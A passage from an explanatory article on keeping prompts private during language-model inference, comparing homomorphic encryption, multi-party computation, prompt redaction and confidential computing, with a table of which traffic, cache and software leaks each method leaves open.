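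*LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates that running a full language model under homomorphic encryption is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference. A single request to Cloudflare's Kimi K2.6 took 8 milliseconds per token. With that slowdown, each token would take 80 seconds to 13 minutes, and a 200-token answer would take 4.4 to 44 hours. *Cachemir* (2026) saves some work by keeping a KV cache under encryption, but the method is still far too slow for a chatbot.

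#### Splitting data among several parties

Multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. If the number is 70 and the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, one server might get 431 and the other 639, which add up to 1,070, or 70. Neither share reveals anything about the number by itself. To compute 3 × 70 + 5, each server multiplies its share by 3, and the first also adds 5. The results are 298 and 917, which add up to 1,215, or 215, the correct answer.

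Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the servers have to exchange data. A language model does such multiplications constantly when it compares the words of a prompt with each other. These systems can handle fairly large models, but they need many rounds of messages and send large amounts of data. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights.

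The data also stays secret only if the servers' owners do not combine their shares. If one provider owns both servers, the data is not protected from that provider. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the cryptographic approaches as impractical for language models so far and uses protected hardware instead.

Customers can also hide part of a prompt at little expense. *LLM-Redactor* tests replacing words at random with similar ones, where a privacy setting *ε* gives the share of words to replace:

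share replaced = 1 / (1 + e^*ε*)

At *ε* = 4 this is about 1.8%, or nine words in 500, which leaves most of the prompt readable. Running a model's first layers on the customer's computer hides the words, but the provider can sometimes work them out from the numbers it receives.

### Which leaks remain

The table compares the methods with the leaks described in earlier sections. Entries that don't name a case are inferences from how each method works.

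| Leak | Confidential computing | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Remain unless the service pads and spaces its packets | Show roughly how many tokens there are | Show roughly how many tokens there are |
| Shared prompt caches | Remain if customers share a cache | The server cannot recognise repeated text | The servers cannot recognise repeated text |
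| Processor caches | Remain, as with TDXRay | Reveal no text | Reveal only shares, unless someone watches every server |
| Faults in the serving software | Remain, as at NEAR AI | Expose only encrypted data | Expose only shares |
| Model substitution | The customer can detect it if the measurement covers the weights | Remains | Remains unless the method also detects cheating |
| Copying a model or testing for training records through its answers | Remains | Remains | Remains |

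An on-path observer can learn as much from a confidential service's traffic as from an ordinary one's, because the protected machine still streams its answers over the network. Timing attacks on speculative decoding and shared caches also still work, because both operate the same way inside the protected machine. The provider still has to add padding and separate its customers' caches, and the customer has to check that the measured software does both.

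Homomorphic encryption removes most of these signals. The encrypted numbers have a standard size, and the server performs the same operations regardless of the text. It can't skip steps when a drafted token is correct, because it can't tell whether the token is correct.

None of these methods hides who sent a request, when, or roughly how long it was. Apple, Google and Meta send requests through relays that other companies run, so that their own servers don't see the user's network address. A business that calls an API with its own credential still identifies itself to the provider.
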